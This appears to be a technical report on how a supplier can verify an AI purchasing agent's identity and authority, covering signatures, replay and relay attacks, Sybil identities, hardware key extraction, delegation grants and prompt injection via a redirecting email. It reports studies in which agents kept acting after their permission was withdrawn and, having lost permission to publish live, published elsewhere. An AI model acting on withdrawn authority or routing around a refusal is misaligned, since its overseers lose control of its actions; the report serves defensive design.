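In AgentDID's exchange, only the claimant proves anything, so a fake supplier could collect a buyer's credentials. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes mutual attestation, in which each agent has to prove its identity to the other with a signature. This kind of attestation does not require special hardware. Every agent has an identity card signed by a Global Agent Registry. The card contains the agent's public key and the upper limit on what it may ever do, and its identifier reflects who developed the agent, which code package it runs and where it is deployed. Before signing the card, the registry also verifies the person who operates the agent.

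The private key stays outside the agent, in a separate program that Zou and colleagues call the kernel. The kernel stores the key in a restricted file, the operating system's keychain or a protected area of the processor, depending on how much protection the operator wants. The agent can ask the kernel for a signature but cannot read the key, so an attacker who takes over the agent with planted instructions can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The attacker may still get the agent to request signatures, and Zou and colleagues assume that the kernel never signs without authorisation.

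The buyer's kernel checks both cards with the registry, draws a 32-byte nonce *n*<sub>A</sub> that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends both to the supplier's kernel. The supplier's kernel checks the signature, draws its own nonce *n*<sub>B</sub>, and signs and returns that. In symbols, the two signatures are

*s*<sub>A</sub> = Sign(*k*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>A</sub>) and *s*<sub>B</sub> = Sign(*k*<sub>B</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>).

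As written, this does not prevent replay, because each side signs only the nonce it drew itself. Suppose a fraudster records *n*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> today and sends them to a different buyer tomorrow. The signature is still valid, and nothing in the signed text shows how old it is or connects it to anything the new buyer asked. The 60-second limit does not help, since a verifier can enforce it only on nonces it issued. The two kernels also compute a shared secret by hashing both nonces and both signatures, so anyone watching an unencrypted connection could copy these values and compute the same secret.

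The usual remedy is for each side to sign the other's nonce as well as its own, together with both names:

*s*<sub>B</sub> = Sign(*k*<sub>B</sub>, *n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>, buyer, supplier).

The supplier cannot have made this signature before the buyer chose *n*<sub>A</sub>. The buyer then signs the same items in reply. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a framework and leave detailed proofs and benchmarks to later papers, so a full specification could still include this change.

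### Signed requests and signed cards

Web Bot Auth, which Buchner and Agarwal suggest for connecting an x401 proof to an agent, is simpler. It is a set of IETF drafts that applies an existing standard for signing web requests to bots and agents, and some large web-security companies already check its signatures. The manufacturer generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its website. For each request, its agent lists the parts it will sign, adds the time, an expiry time and a key identifier, and signs the result. It sends the signature, the list and the directory's location in the request's headers. The supplier's server fetches the directory, rebuilds the signed text from the request, and checks the signature.

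A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody who can use a key listed on the manufacturer's website. The manufacturer's control of its domain name therefore serves as a credential, with no separate issuer. However, the signature may cover only the name of the supplier's site, in which case anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different order until it expires. The supplier should require the signature to cover the exact web address and a hash of the order too. Because a nonce is optional, the supplier also has to remember recent signatures or issue its own nonce.

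In A2A, an agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file with its name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Since 2025, the A2A specification has let the publisher sign this card. The signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. But anyone can copy a signed card, so the verifier also needs a fresh signature from a key that the card's publisher vouches for. In the bearings example, the card is more useful to the buyer, who wants to know whether it has reached the real supplier.

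The publisher may also exaggerate. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, in which a malicious agent used its card to win all the tasks on offer without breaking any authentication. InterSAGE requires a separate credential for each skill or tool. The skill's author or the tool's provider signs the credential, which names the agent that may use it. This prevents an agent from listing a tool it has no permission to use, but a skill's author can still describe a poor skill as a good one.

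### What a valid signature proves

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, state the claim behind all these designs as a theorem. Let *v* be an identifier, *K*<sub>v</sub> the public key registered for it and owner(*v*) the agent that registered it. The supplier accepts a stranger as agent *X* if the stranger supplies *v* and a signature *s* on the challenge *m* such that

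Verify(*K*<sub>v</sub>, *m*, *s*) = true and owner(*v*) = *X*.

According to the theorem, a party without *X*'s private key has only a negligible chance of being accepted. The theorem assumes that no two agents share an identifier and that signatures are unforgeable, meaning that an attacker who has collected signatures on any messages it chooses still cannot compute a valid signature on a new message. An impostor who presents *X*'s identifier must therefore forge a signature, and one who presents another identifier is identified as that identifier's owner.

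The supplier also has to look up the right key. For this, Ramil and colleagues assume that an agent's identifier is computed from its public key, so nobody else can register it first, and that the verifier reads the registry's final record instead of an old copy or an unconfirmed change.

Ramil and colleagues' formal definition of impersonation does not quite match their theorem. Under the definition, a party impersonates *X* when its signature is valid and its identifier belongs to somebody other than *X*, which includes an honest stranger who signs under its own name. They say in a later remark that this is not impersonation, so the condition in the theorem is the better guide.

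A valid signature on a fresh message shows that the key's owner signed that message, provided that nobody can forge signatures, nobody else can use the private key, and the lookup returns the right public key. It doesn't show which company owns the key, or whether the party that delivered the signature also made it.

### Replay and relay

A verifier can stop replay, the reuse of a recorded answer, by requiring a signed nonce and accepting it only once. If a Web Bot Auth signature has no nonce, an attacker can reuse it until it expires, unless the verifier keeps a record of the signatures it has accepted.

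A relay attack uses a fresh answer from the real agent. Suppose a fraudster pretends to sell gaskets and asks the manufacturer's agent to authenticate itself, while claiming to the bearings supplier to be that agent. The supplier sends the fraudster a nonce. The fraudster passes it to the manufacturer's agent as its own challenge, gets a signature, and sends the signature to the supplier. The supplier then has a signature on a fresh nonce, made with the right key, even though the fraudster never stole the key or forged anything.

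The theorem does not cover this attack, because the genuine agent signed the message. The proof shows that any successful impostor could be used to forge signatures, but unforgeability concerns only messages that the genuine agent has not signed.

The main defence is to include the verifier's name and the order in the signed message, as in the exchange at the start of this report. The manufacturer's agent would then sign a message addressed to the gasket seller, and the bearings supplier would reject it. In AgentDID, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the claimant signs the nonce and the credentials but not the verifier's name, so a relayed presentation would pass the credential check.

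A fraudster might also relay a whole exchange unchanged and then take over the conversation. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS against such impostors. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites. Usually only the server proves its identity in the opening exchange, and the client later sends a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who has it, so a thief can reuse it. In mutual TLS, both sides sign part of the exchange that sets up the encryption, so somebody in the middle who passes messages along can't read or change what follows.

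That protection covers only a single connection. If the order passes through a purchasing platform, it travels over two connections, one from the manufacturer to the platform and another from the platform to the supplier. Budzyn and colleagues therefore also sign each message, so that the final recipient can detect changes made along the way. None of these defences can stop an agent with genuine credentials from deliberately misusing them. It can sign whatever a fraudster asks it to, or take on a task and pass it to a much worse agent, and the verifier will still see valid signatures.

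### Stolen keys and bad issuers

Anyone who steals an agent's private key can pass every test described so far. Storing the key outside the agent makes theft harder, and short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful. In AgentDID, the manufacturer can use the administrative key to replace a stolen operational key while keeping the agent's identifier. Budzyn and colleagues propose renewing certificates automatically, and replacing an agent's keys or withdrawing its credentials when monitoring detects that it has been compromised.

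Withdrawing an identity works only if verifiers find out about it. Budzyn and colleagues point out that a withdrawn identity may keep working until its current certificate expires, unless the verifier checks the registry each time. If certificates last an hour, a thief who steals a key just after renewal can use it for nearly an hour, whereas checking every time stops the thief once the owner reports the theft. But then a registry outage also stops honest buyers, so the supplier might check every time for orders on credit and accept a recent copy of the record for price requests.

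A dishonest issuer can sign a credential stating that a fraudster's key belongs to the manufacturer. The credential will pass cryptographic checks even though no one has stolen a key. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their job correctly, and Zou and colleagues assume the same of the Global Agent Registry.

InterSAGE spreads some of the risk by having different parties confirm the developer, the code and the operator before the registry signs an agent's card. A thief with only the operator's login cannot claim a different developer. But other agents trust a card because of the registry's signature, so a dishonest registry could sign a card with false details in every field. Zou and colleagues say the protocol cannot handle theft of the registry's main key.

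The supplier can ask for credentials from two issuers. If each wrongly vouches for one fraudster in a hundred and their mistakes are independent, both will vouch for only one in ten thousand. Independence is hard to get because two issuers who consult the same company register will repeat its errors. Issuers could also publish every credential they sign, as certificate authorities now do for secure websites. The manufacturer could then watch for credentials in its name that it never requested, although it would find a false one only after the issuer had signed it.

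Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with its declared model, a check that does not rely on trusting an issuer. In their example, an agent's response times average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and a shift of more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds), such as a rise to 280, triggers an alarm. The alarm does not prove fraud, since a slow network could have the same effect, and a replacement model would not trigger it if response times stayed within 45 milliseconds of the average. The check also cannot be used on an unknown agent's first request, because there are no earlier response times to compare. Experiments on recognising a model from its answers come later in this report.

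### One party with many identities

If new identities are easy to create, a fraudster can open a thousand, collect a small amount of credit under each, and abandon them, all without impersonating anyone. John Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed how hard it is to prevent without an authority that certifies identities.

Douceur first considered a verifier that gives each identity a task requiring computing power, storage or communication. A party with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least ⌊*ρ*⌋ participants (*ρ* rounded down). The verifier can limit the number of false identities only if it tests every identity at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can do the tasks in turn and acquire any number of identities. A supplier whose customers arrive over months cannot test them all at once.

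Requiring known participants to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs *q* participants to vouch for it, *q* dishonest participants can vouch for any number of invented identities. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among participants.

Ramil and colleagues say their theorem covers only the impersonation of an existing agent. They rely on the cost of registration to discourage mass creation of identities. That cost can be small. Registering a DID in AgentDID took about 15 seconds, and Xu and colleagues estimated the price at $0.88 on Ethereum's main network, or $880 for a thousand identities. This might deter somebody who only wants to flood the supplier with price requests, but not somebody who expects to get €40,000 worth of bearings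 without paying.

A better defence is to count something scarcer than identifiers, such as registered companies. The supplier can demand a credential that names the company behind an agent, and set one credit limit for that company however many agents it runs. It can also ask new customers for a deposit, or raise their credit limits only as they pay their bills. In many places, though, a fraudster can register several shell companies for a modest fee, so the supplier also has to check who owns each company or how long it has been in business.

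### Tying a key to running software

With the checks described so far, the manufacturer could give its agent's key to a different program and nobody would notice. Hardware attestation is meant to reveal such a switch. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that is supposed to stop even the machine's owner from reading a program's data or changing its code. An exchange might run as follows.

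1. The supplier's agent sends a nonce *N*.
2. The program in the protected area generates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
3. The hardware computes *h*, a hash of the program that it loaded, and signs a report with *h*, the new public key *K* and *N*. The maker of the hardware has certified the signing key.
4. The supplier's agent checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and looks for *h* on its list of approved programs.
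5. It then requires a signature with *K* on every message, including the order.

If the report did not contain *K*, a fraudster could obtain a report from a genuine machine and communicate from another. The manufacturer must also vouch for *K*, since anyone can run an approved program. The hash changes with every update, so an honest buyer who installs a security fix will fail the check until the supplier adds the new version to its list. The hash also covers only what the hardware measured when it loaded the program, so instructions planted later don't change it.

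In many agents, a small program on the operator's machine sends text to a model provider and acts on the replies. Attesting that program does not prove that the replies came from the provider. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with verifiable execution traces. It treats the host, the party whose machine runs the agent, as the attacker. A host can swap the model, change the agent's inputs or make up its outputs, and the paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for money.

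One design gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so changing the listed model creates a new identity. With each output, the agent supplies a proof for every step that produced it. The verifier checks each proof and confirms that the steps are consistent, for example that the model received the same price the data service sent.

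Each component can use a different kind of proof. Grigor and colleagues give these rough estimates of the cost.

| Kind of proof | Best suited to | Whom the verifier must trust | Running cost compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware that runs the component | Models and tools on the host's machine | Hardware maker and the protected area | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Secure hardware that forwards requests | Outside services, with data that is not secret | The same, plus the outside service | About the same |
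| Notarised web session | Outside services, with secret data | A notary and the outside service | 2 to 5 times |
| A committee that repeats the work | Small programs that always give the same result | A majority of the committee | One run per member |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Very small models and tools | The mathematics | 100 to 10,000 times |

For agents that call an outside model, Grigor and colleagues prefer the notarised web session. The host and a notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the model provider. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the contents. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange, a kind of sealed record. The host can show the supplier the model's answer while hiding its password for the service. The model provider does not have to change anything. In tests, a notarised call usually took less than three times as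 long as an ordinary one.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined scheme is secure if the scheme for each component is secure. But the proof covers only attackers that all of those schemes can resist, so one weak component weakens the combined scheme. It also assumes that the outside services behave correctly. If the model provider quietly substitutes a cheaper model, the notary will certify the cheaper model's answer.

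A host can also run the agent repeatedly and show only the result it likes. Suppose the buyer's agent would approve a reckless order in 5% of runs. A host that runs it 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and the trace for that run would be genuine. Grigor and colleagues list this selective disclosure among the host's powers and treat complete independence from the host as a goal for later work.

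### Physical attacks on secure hardware

Grigor and colleagues also warn that attackers can extract keys from secure hardware. In October 2025, university researchers published two such attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. They put a probe, made from parts costing about $1,000 or less, between a server's processor and its memory. The memory was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text. The researchers used these repetitions to recover keys, including keys that sign attestation reports.

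With such a key, an attacker can use any computer to sign a false report that an approved program is running. These reports pass verification until the hardware maker withdraws the key's certificate. The chip makers consider attacks that need physical access to be outside what these products are designed to stop. That position makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider to guard them. It is less reassuring for the supplier, because the operator of an unknown agent is the party that attestation is supposed to check, and may own the machine.

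The supplier can accept attestation only from machines in data centres whose owners have no stake in the order, and ask the cloud provider to confirm where the machine is. It then relies on the provider as another issuer. Ramil and colleagues leave out secure hardware so that their design works on any machine, and have to rely on behavioural checks instead. For orders on credit, attestation is best treated as one more piece of evidence. It is useful against an operator who would have to buy equipment and learn to use it, but offers little protection against a determined one.

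### Who should issue identities

Supporters of a central registry can point to Douceur's result. If one authority checks every applicant, it can limit how many identities each company gets. It also gives verifiers a single place to look for withdrawn credentials and gives fraud victims somebody to complain to. In InterSAGE, two agents from companies with no earlier contact can check each other's cards because both already have the registry's public key.

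Such a registry can refuse applicants or charge them heavily, and anyone who steals its main key can create false identities for everybody. Ramil and colleagues also argue that central registration suits agents badly, because operators copy and retire them within seconds, on platforms that don't trust each other and have no common registrar. Xu and colleagues add that a central service can become a bottleneck. With decentralised identifiers, the manufacturer creates its own identifier and keeps it when it changes software or cloud provider.

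The evidence so far does not favour decentralised systems on speed. In AgentDID, the credential check took about 6.5 seconds because the agents were waiting for the ledger, whereas an ordinary secure web connection, which depends on central certificate authorities, usually opens in well under a second. Caching would narrow the difference, but agents might then rely on outdated records. Zou and colleagues built an earlier system on a blockchain, but moved away from it because of slow transactions, fees and the need for everyone to share a ledger. They now allow the registry to be a single service, a federation or a ledger.

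Decentralised identifiers also leave much of the need for trusted parties in place. They establish who controls a name, but the supplier wants to know which company is behind it, and a ledger alone cannot establish that. AgentDID's verifier keeps a list of trusted issuers. Budzyn and colleagues use a ledger to distribute keys and state that it "is not the root of trust". Ramil and colleagues concede that if an agent's owner uses a pseudonym, their framework can prove which identifier is liable but cannot force payment beyond any deposit made in advance.

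For the bearings order, the identifier's format matters less than whether someone reliable links it to a company the supplier can invoice and sue. The manufacturer's domain name and company register entry already provide much of that link, through many registrars and national authorities rather than one global registry.

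## Proving authority through delegation

Proof of the claimant's origin does not show whether the manufacturer allowed it to order €40,000 of bearings on credit. The manufacturer might run one agent to answer customers and another to schedule repairs. Both would have genuine credentials but no permission to buy.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that this gap is older than AI agents. A finance director may act on a delegation that her company has since amended, or a company may pay into a bank account that changed after somebody approved the invoice. The login is genuine in both cases. When an agent pays, though, no person is there to notice an unfamiliar payee.

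### What a grant contains

A principal gives an agent provable authority by signing a delegation credential, or grant. For the bearings order it might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What the supplier's agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The manufacturer, through its head of purchasing | She may commit the company to this sum |
| Agent | The holder of key *K* | The claimant signs a fresh nonce with *K* |
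| Permitted action | Order bearings from this supplier, with up to 60 days to pay | The order fits the description |
| Spending limit | €40,000 per order and €60,000 per month | The price, and the total of earlier orders |
| Period | 1 to 31 October | The current date |
| Passing it on | Not allowed | The claimant is the agent that the grant names |
| Withdrawal | A web address that reports the grant's status | The manufacturer has not withdrawn the grant |
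| Signature | The head of purchasing's signature over every field above | The signature is valid under her public key |

The supplier can check the monthly total only because this grant covers no other supplier. If the agent could spend the €60,000 anywhere, someone else would have to track the total.

The first row is the hardest to check. A warehouse clerk may also have a company key and could sign a grant for any sum. Blackburn and colleagues therefore have each organisation keep a versioned record of who may act, up to what limit and with whose agreement. Every grant refers to that record. In their example, a finance director may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. The record lets her delegate much less, and her purchasing agent may pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

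### Narrowing along a chain

An agent with a grant may pass part of the work, and part of the permission, to another agent. Let *A*<sub>i</sub> be the actions that grant *i* permits, *L*<sub>i</sub> its spending limit and *T*<sub>i</sub> its period. The next grant is valid only if the holder of grant *i* was allowed to pass it on and signed the new one, and if

*A*<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>i</sub>, *L*<sub>i+1</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>i</sub> and *T*<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ *T*<sub>i</sub>.

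Permission can pass through a chain of agents, for example when a manufacturer uses several agents to buy spare parts. Each agent may pass on the same permission it received or a narrower one, but never a wider one.

1. The manufacturer allows its purchasing agent to spend up to €10,000 per order on spare parts in October.
2. The purchasing agent allows a maintenance agent to spend up to €4,000 per order on bearings in the second week of October.
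3. The maintenance agent signs a grant of €6,000 per order for an agent that looks for suppliers.

All the signatures are valid. The second grant passes because 4,000 is less than 10,000, and the third fails because 6,000 is more than 4,000. A supplier that compared the last grant only with the first would miss the error, since 6,000 is less than 10,000. Partly for this reason, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires verifiers to validate the entire chain. It also lets them limit the chain's length.

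The supplier should refuse even if the last agent orders only €3,000 worth of bearings, which every limit in the chain would cover. An agent that delegates more authority than it has is either faulty or controlled by someone else, so its other grants deserve no more trust than the excessive one.

Narrowing the permission at each delegation does not limit total spending. The purchasing agent could authorize three agents to spend €4,000 each, €12,000 in total, without any link widening the permission. If the manufacturer meant €10,000 to be the limit for the whole month, some program has to add up the orders.

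Sums of money are also unusually easy to compare. It is less obvious whether permission to accept a substitute part is narrower than permission to negotiate delivery terms. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation as a contract between a person and an agent, acknowledges that the ordering of permissions from broad to narrow differs between domains. The manufacturer and the supplier would need to agree on an ordering before either could tell whether a link had narrowed the permissions.

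### A formal condition for authority

Ramil and colleagues define when an agent *X* may perform an action *p* for a person *u* at time *t*. Authorized(*u*, *X*, *p*, *t*) is true exactly when

- (*u*, *X*) ∈ Own, meaning that *u* is the agent's registered owner;
- (*u*, *X*, *p*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) ∈ Del for some *t*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>2</sub>, meaning that *u* delegated *p* to the agent for a period that includes *t*; and
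- Revoked(*u*, *X*, *p*, *t*) is false, meaning that *u* has not withdrawn the delegation by time *t*.

If the owner delegates an action for all of October and withdraws the delegation on the 20th, the condition holds on the 15th and fails on the 21st. Ramil and colleagues prove that a wallet program on a shared ledger will carry out the action if and only if the condition is true, provided that fewer than a third of the computers maintaining the ledger are faulty. The proof is short because the program tests exactly this condition, and honest computers all reach the same result.

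The supplier's warehouse does not run on a ledger, so the theorem does not protect it, but its order system can apply the same test with two additions. First, the system has to track money already spent. The condition has no term for this, so a permission to trade up to $50,000 still holds after the first $50,000 trade. Second, the condition covers only a single link from a person to an agent, so for a chain the supplier has to test every link and apply the narrowing rule between them.

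### Turning an instruction into a permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes grants built from OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect.

1. She logs in to an identity provider, which signs an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list what it is unable to do.
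3. She signs a delegation token with the agent's permissions and an expiry date. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent.
4. The supplier checks all three tokens before it grants access.

The list of limitations can matter as much as the permissions. South and colleagues describe a medical portal that gives a text-only agent a doctor's full access. The agent cannot watch a specialist's video assessment, so it produces a diagnosis without it. If the portal had received the list of the agent's limitations, it could have asked a human to review the video.

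The tokens are useful only if the supplier can check an order against the permission they contain. The manager may have told her agent to "keep us in bearings this month and don't overspend". The supplier cannot test a €40,000 order against that sentence, and two language models might reasonably disagree about whether it allows the order. South and colleagues conclude that plain language is too ambiguous to enforce on its own. They propose that a language model translate it into structured rules. The manager then corrects and approves the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. In this case, the rules might allow orders from two named suppliers, up to €40,000 each, until 31 October.

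They recommend basing rules on resources rather than tasks, because an organisation can list its resources, such as files, accounts and services, but not everything an agent might do with them. In their example, a user gives an agent access to one project's directories and blocks it from the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that names each directory and folder.

A bad translation can still produce a valid grant. If the model writes €40,000 where the manager meant €4,000, only her review can catch the mistake, because the supplier sees the approved rule but not the original instruction. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to later work.

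### A check outside the model

Provable Authority leaves the final decision to ordinary software. The language model may compare invoices and propose a payment, but it never holds the bank credentials or the power to execute the payment. Blackburn and colleagues call the line between the model and this software the "sovereignty boundary". The software is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so a persuasive email cannot change its rules.

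1. The program writes the proposed payment in a fixed format and computes its hash.
2. It checks the agent's registration and grant, the company's record of authority and any other evidence the company requires, such as sanctions screening. It also checks that nobody has withdrawn any of these.
3. It reserves the sum against the agent's limit.
4. If the company's policy calls for human approval, the approvers confirm the same hash, and the program repeats its checks.
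5. It issues a credential that works once, for that hash only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The software that connects to the payment network recomputes the hash from the actual instruction, uses up the credential and submits the payment.

The reservation prevents simultaneous payments from together exceeding the agent's monthly allowance. If $5,000 remains and two requests for $4,000 arrive at once, a program that reads the balance for both before subtracting either will approve both. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the requests queue. The first reserves $4,000, and the second fails because only $1,000 remains.

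For step 2, the program may rely on a stored record that a grant is still in force, but only if

current time − time of record ≤ min(*t*<sub>risk</sub>, *t*<sub>policy</sub>),

where *t*<sub>risk</sub> is the longest delay allowed for a payment of that risk and *t*<sub>policy</sub> the longest that the company's policy allows. If these were ten minutes and five, a six-minute-old record would fail. A new payee, a changed destination or a large sum requires a live check.

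*Provable Authority* is a white paper from ChainIT, which sells the system, and it reports no tests. Verifiers would have to trust ChainIT's signing keys, and the paper lists a compromise of the infrastructure behind those keys as a remaining risk. The steps it details protect payments, but the supplier would lose the bearings when they leave the warehouse, sixty days before payment is due. The supplier therefore needs its own deterministic check in the program that releases goods on credit.

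### Permission withdrawn before the action

Suppose the supplier's agent checks the grant at 10:00, the manufacturer withdraws it at 10:02, and the order system books the order at 10:05. The order is unauthorized, even though every check was correct when it was made.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the software did. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, one approved script was changed before it ran. In the other twelve, the approval had never matched the action. One product displayed a command without some of its arguments, so the user approved less than the agent executed.

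He then tested whether agents notice when they lose permission. Their instructions allowed changes only while an approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition. Each cell in the table gives the number of unauthorised completions in 36 trials.

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
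| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because they exclude trials that its provider's safety filter refused. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 trials the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. The strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool, so a supplier should not count on an agent to ask whether its permission still holds.

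Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. No unauthorised change got past this check, but that was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The timing result is more informative, as the check added less than a millisecond on average in an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Agents could also continue a task after a refusal. In 11 of 12 coding trials with the three strongest models, the agent lost its permission to publish to the live system and then published to a test system, for which it had separate permission.

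Santos-Grueiro also requires a single approval to pass every test by itself. Suppose a manager approves an order, approves it again at the new price after the price rises, and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval, at the old price, is still in force. A program that checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches today's price would find the first approval for one check and the second for the other. It would accept the order even though no approval in force covers today's price.

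The supplier cannot freeze the manufacturer's approval service while booking an order in its own system. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact order, valid for a time *τ*. If each company's clock is accurate to within *ε*, the supplier can use the reservation for at most *τ* + 2*ε* after it was issued, even if the manufacturer has changed its mind. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to within one second, the limit is 32 seconds.

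Ramil and colleagues delay large actions instead. In their example, a trade above $10,000 waits for 64 additions to the ledger, about 13 minutes, while a withdrawal of authority takes about 20 additions to become final. A withdrawal in the first eight minutes or so is sure to stop the trade. Part of their proof treats any withdrawal during the wait as early enough, but they acknowledge in their example that one made after 50 additions may not become final in time. Bearings take hours to pack, so the supplier can take a simpler precaution and check the grant again before the lorry leaves.

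### Permission that lasts too long

Someone has to remember to withdraw a permission, and coding agents often keep access for a whole task when they need it for only one part. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that removes the access when that part ends. The system rejected all ten later attempts to use the old access, while a comparison system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. Both completed the same tasks. Ten attempts is a small number, but the result follows almost directly from the design. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies the same problem in eight production agents and finds that matching each request more closely to the original consent reduces the exposure but does not remove it. The manufacturer could apply the idea by ending the grant when the bearings arrive rather than at the end of the month.

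The opposite problem arises when the permission behind an order expires before the order is completed. The manufacturer's grant expires on 31 October, but the payment may not be due until December. The supplier then needs to show that the grant was in force when it accepted the order, so it should keep the grant, the signed order and the status record from that moment. Under Provable Authority, withdrawing a grant adds a new entry and leaves the old grant unaltered, so an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. Blackburn and colleagues do not claim that such records settle who must pay.

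### Chains across companies

Suppose the manufacturer hires a purchasing firm, whose agent passes the order to a freight broker's agent. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single grant well but cannot chain several, and that no standard in use verifies longer chains. Vendors sell agent credentials in incompatible formats, so the supplier might have to read three grants in three different ways.

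The supplier also has to check three withdrawal services, because a grant is invalid if the manufacturer has withdrawn the grant above it. If each service responds 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all three respond about 97% of the time. For the remaining 3% of orders, the supplier must either refuse the order or rely on an old record. The manufacturer could avoid this by giving the broker's agent a direct grant, but it would then have to know about that agent, which it hired the purchasing firm to find.

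The law offers limited help when a delegation chain fails. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on an industry conference, existing delegation law was designed for estate agents and other human representatives. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for cases where an autonomous agent exceeds its mandate.

### When a genuine agent misuses its permission

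*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. One user gave the name of a file in that directory that happened to hold the computer company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

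A purchasing agent is in the compiler's position when it reads an email that tells it to send the next order to a new warehouse. Santos-Grueiro assumes an attacker of this kind, who controls text that the agent reads and can induce it to propose a different action. The agent's key, software and grant are all genuine, so better proof of any of them would not expose the fraud. But a narrower grant that lists the permitted delivery addresses would let the supplier's agent refuse the new warehouse without knowing about the email. South and colleagues similarly argue that structured permissions limit the damage even when somebody has tricked the model.

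They do not help against a fraudster who stays inside the limits, for example by getting the agent to order bearings that the factory doesn't need. Blackburn and colleagues concede that their checks cannot stop a hijacked agent that can still use its key, or an authorised person who has been deceived about an invoice.

The supplier's agent can become a confused deputy too. If it can read every customer's confidential prices, a persuasive stranger may get it to open the wrong file. Hardy's remedy was for users to give the compiler a permission along with the file name, so that it could write only where the user was entitled to. Similarly, when a claimant proves that it acts for the manufacturer, the supplier can have ordinary software open a connection to only that manufacturer's prices. The supplier's agent answers through that connection, so it has no access to other customers' prices, however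 convincing the claimant's messages are.

### Confirmation by a person

At the top of the ladder, the supplier asks a human at the manufacturer for confirmation. Provable Authority requires that the approver have their own authority for the sum. Their approval covers one payment and doesn't change the agent's limit.

The supplier also needs evidence that a human approved the order, since an agent with its manager's password can confirm the order itself. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, told the conference that passkeys have the same weakness. His company has released an open-source specification that adds a check for a live face. This check makes it harder for an agent to approve its own requests, but it doesn't show that the person read the order.

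Frequent requests make careful reading less likely. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users grant permission without proper review, and Ryan Galluzzo of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology warned the conference about "consent exhaustion". Neither reports how often this happens. Forrest said some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them. If each of a hundred agents asked for five approvals a day, and each approval took a minute to read, the manager would spend more than eight hours a day on them. A fraudster could also slip a bad order in among routine ones. The supplier receives the same signature whether or not the manager read the order.

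Blackburn and colleagues let an agent act alone within the authority it has been granted, but require it to call in a person for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher sum or an irreversible payment. South and colleagues would use written rules for clear cases and ask a human about anything the rules neither permit nor forbid. They admit that sorting the cases is difficult, since the system may ask too often or let a dangerous request through without human review. A fraudster could also get around a fixed threshold by splitting one €40,000 order into ten of €4,000, so the rule has to check the total as well as each order.

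A first order on credit from an unknown agent meets nearly all of these criteria. The customer's agent is new, the sum is large, and the supplier would struggle to get the bearings back. One call to a number already on file takes little effort by comparison. Once the manufacturer has confirmed the agent, its address and its monthly limit, the supplier can rely on the grant for repeat orders that match those details, and call again when any of them changes.

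## What game theory and statistics say about challenging a liar

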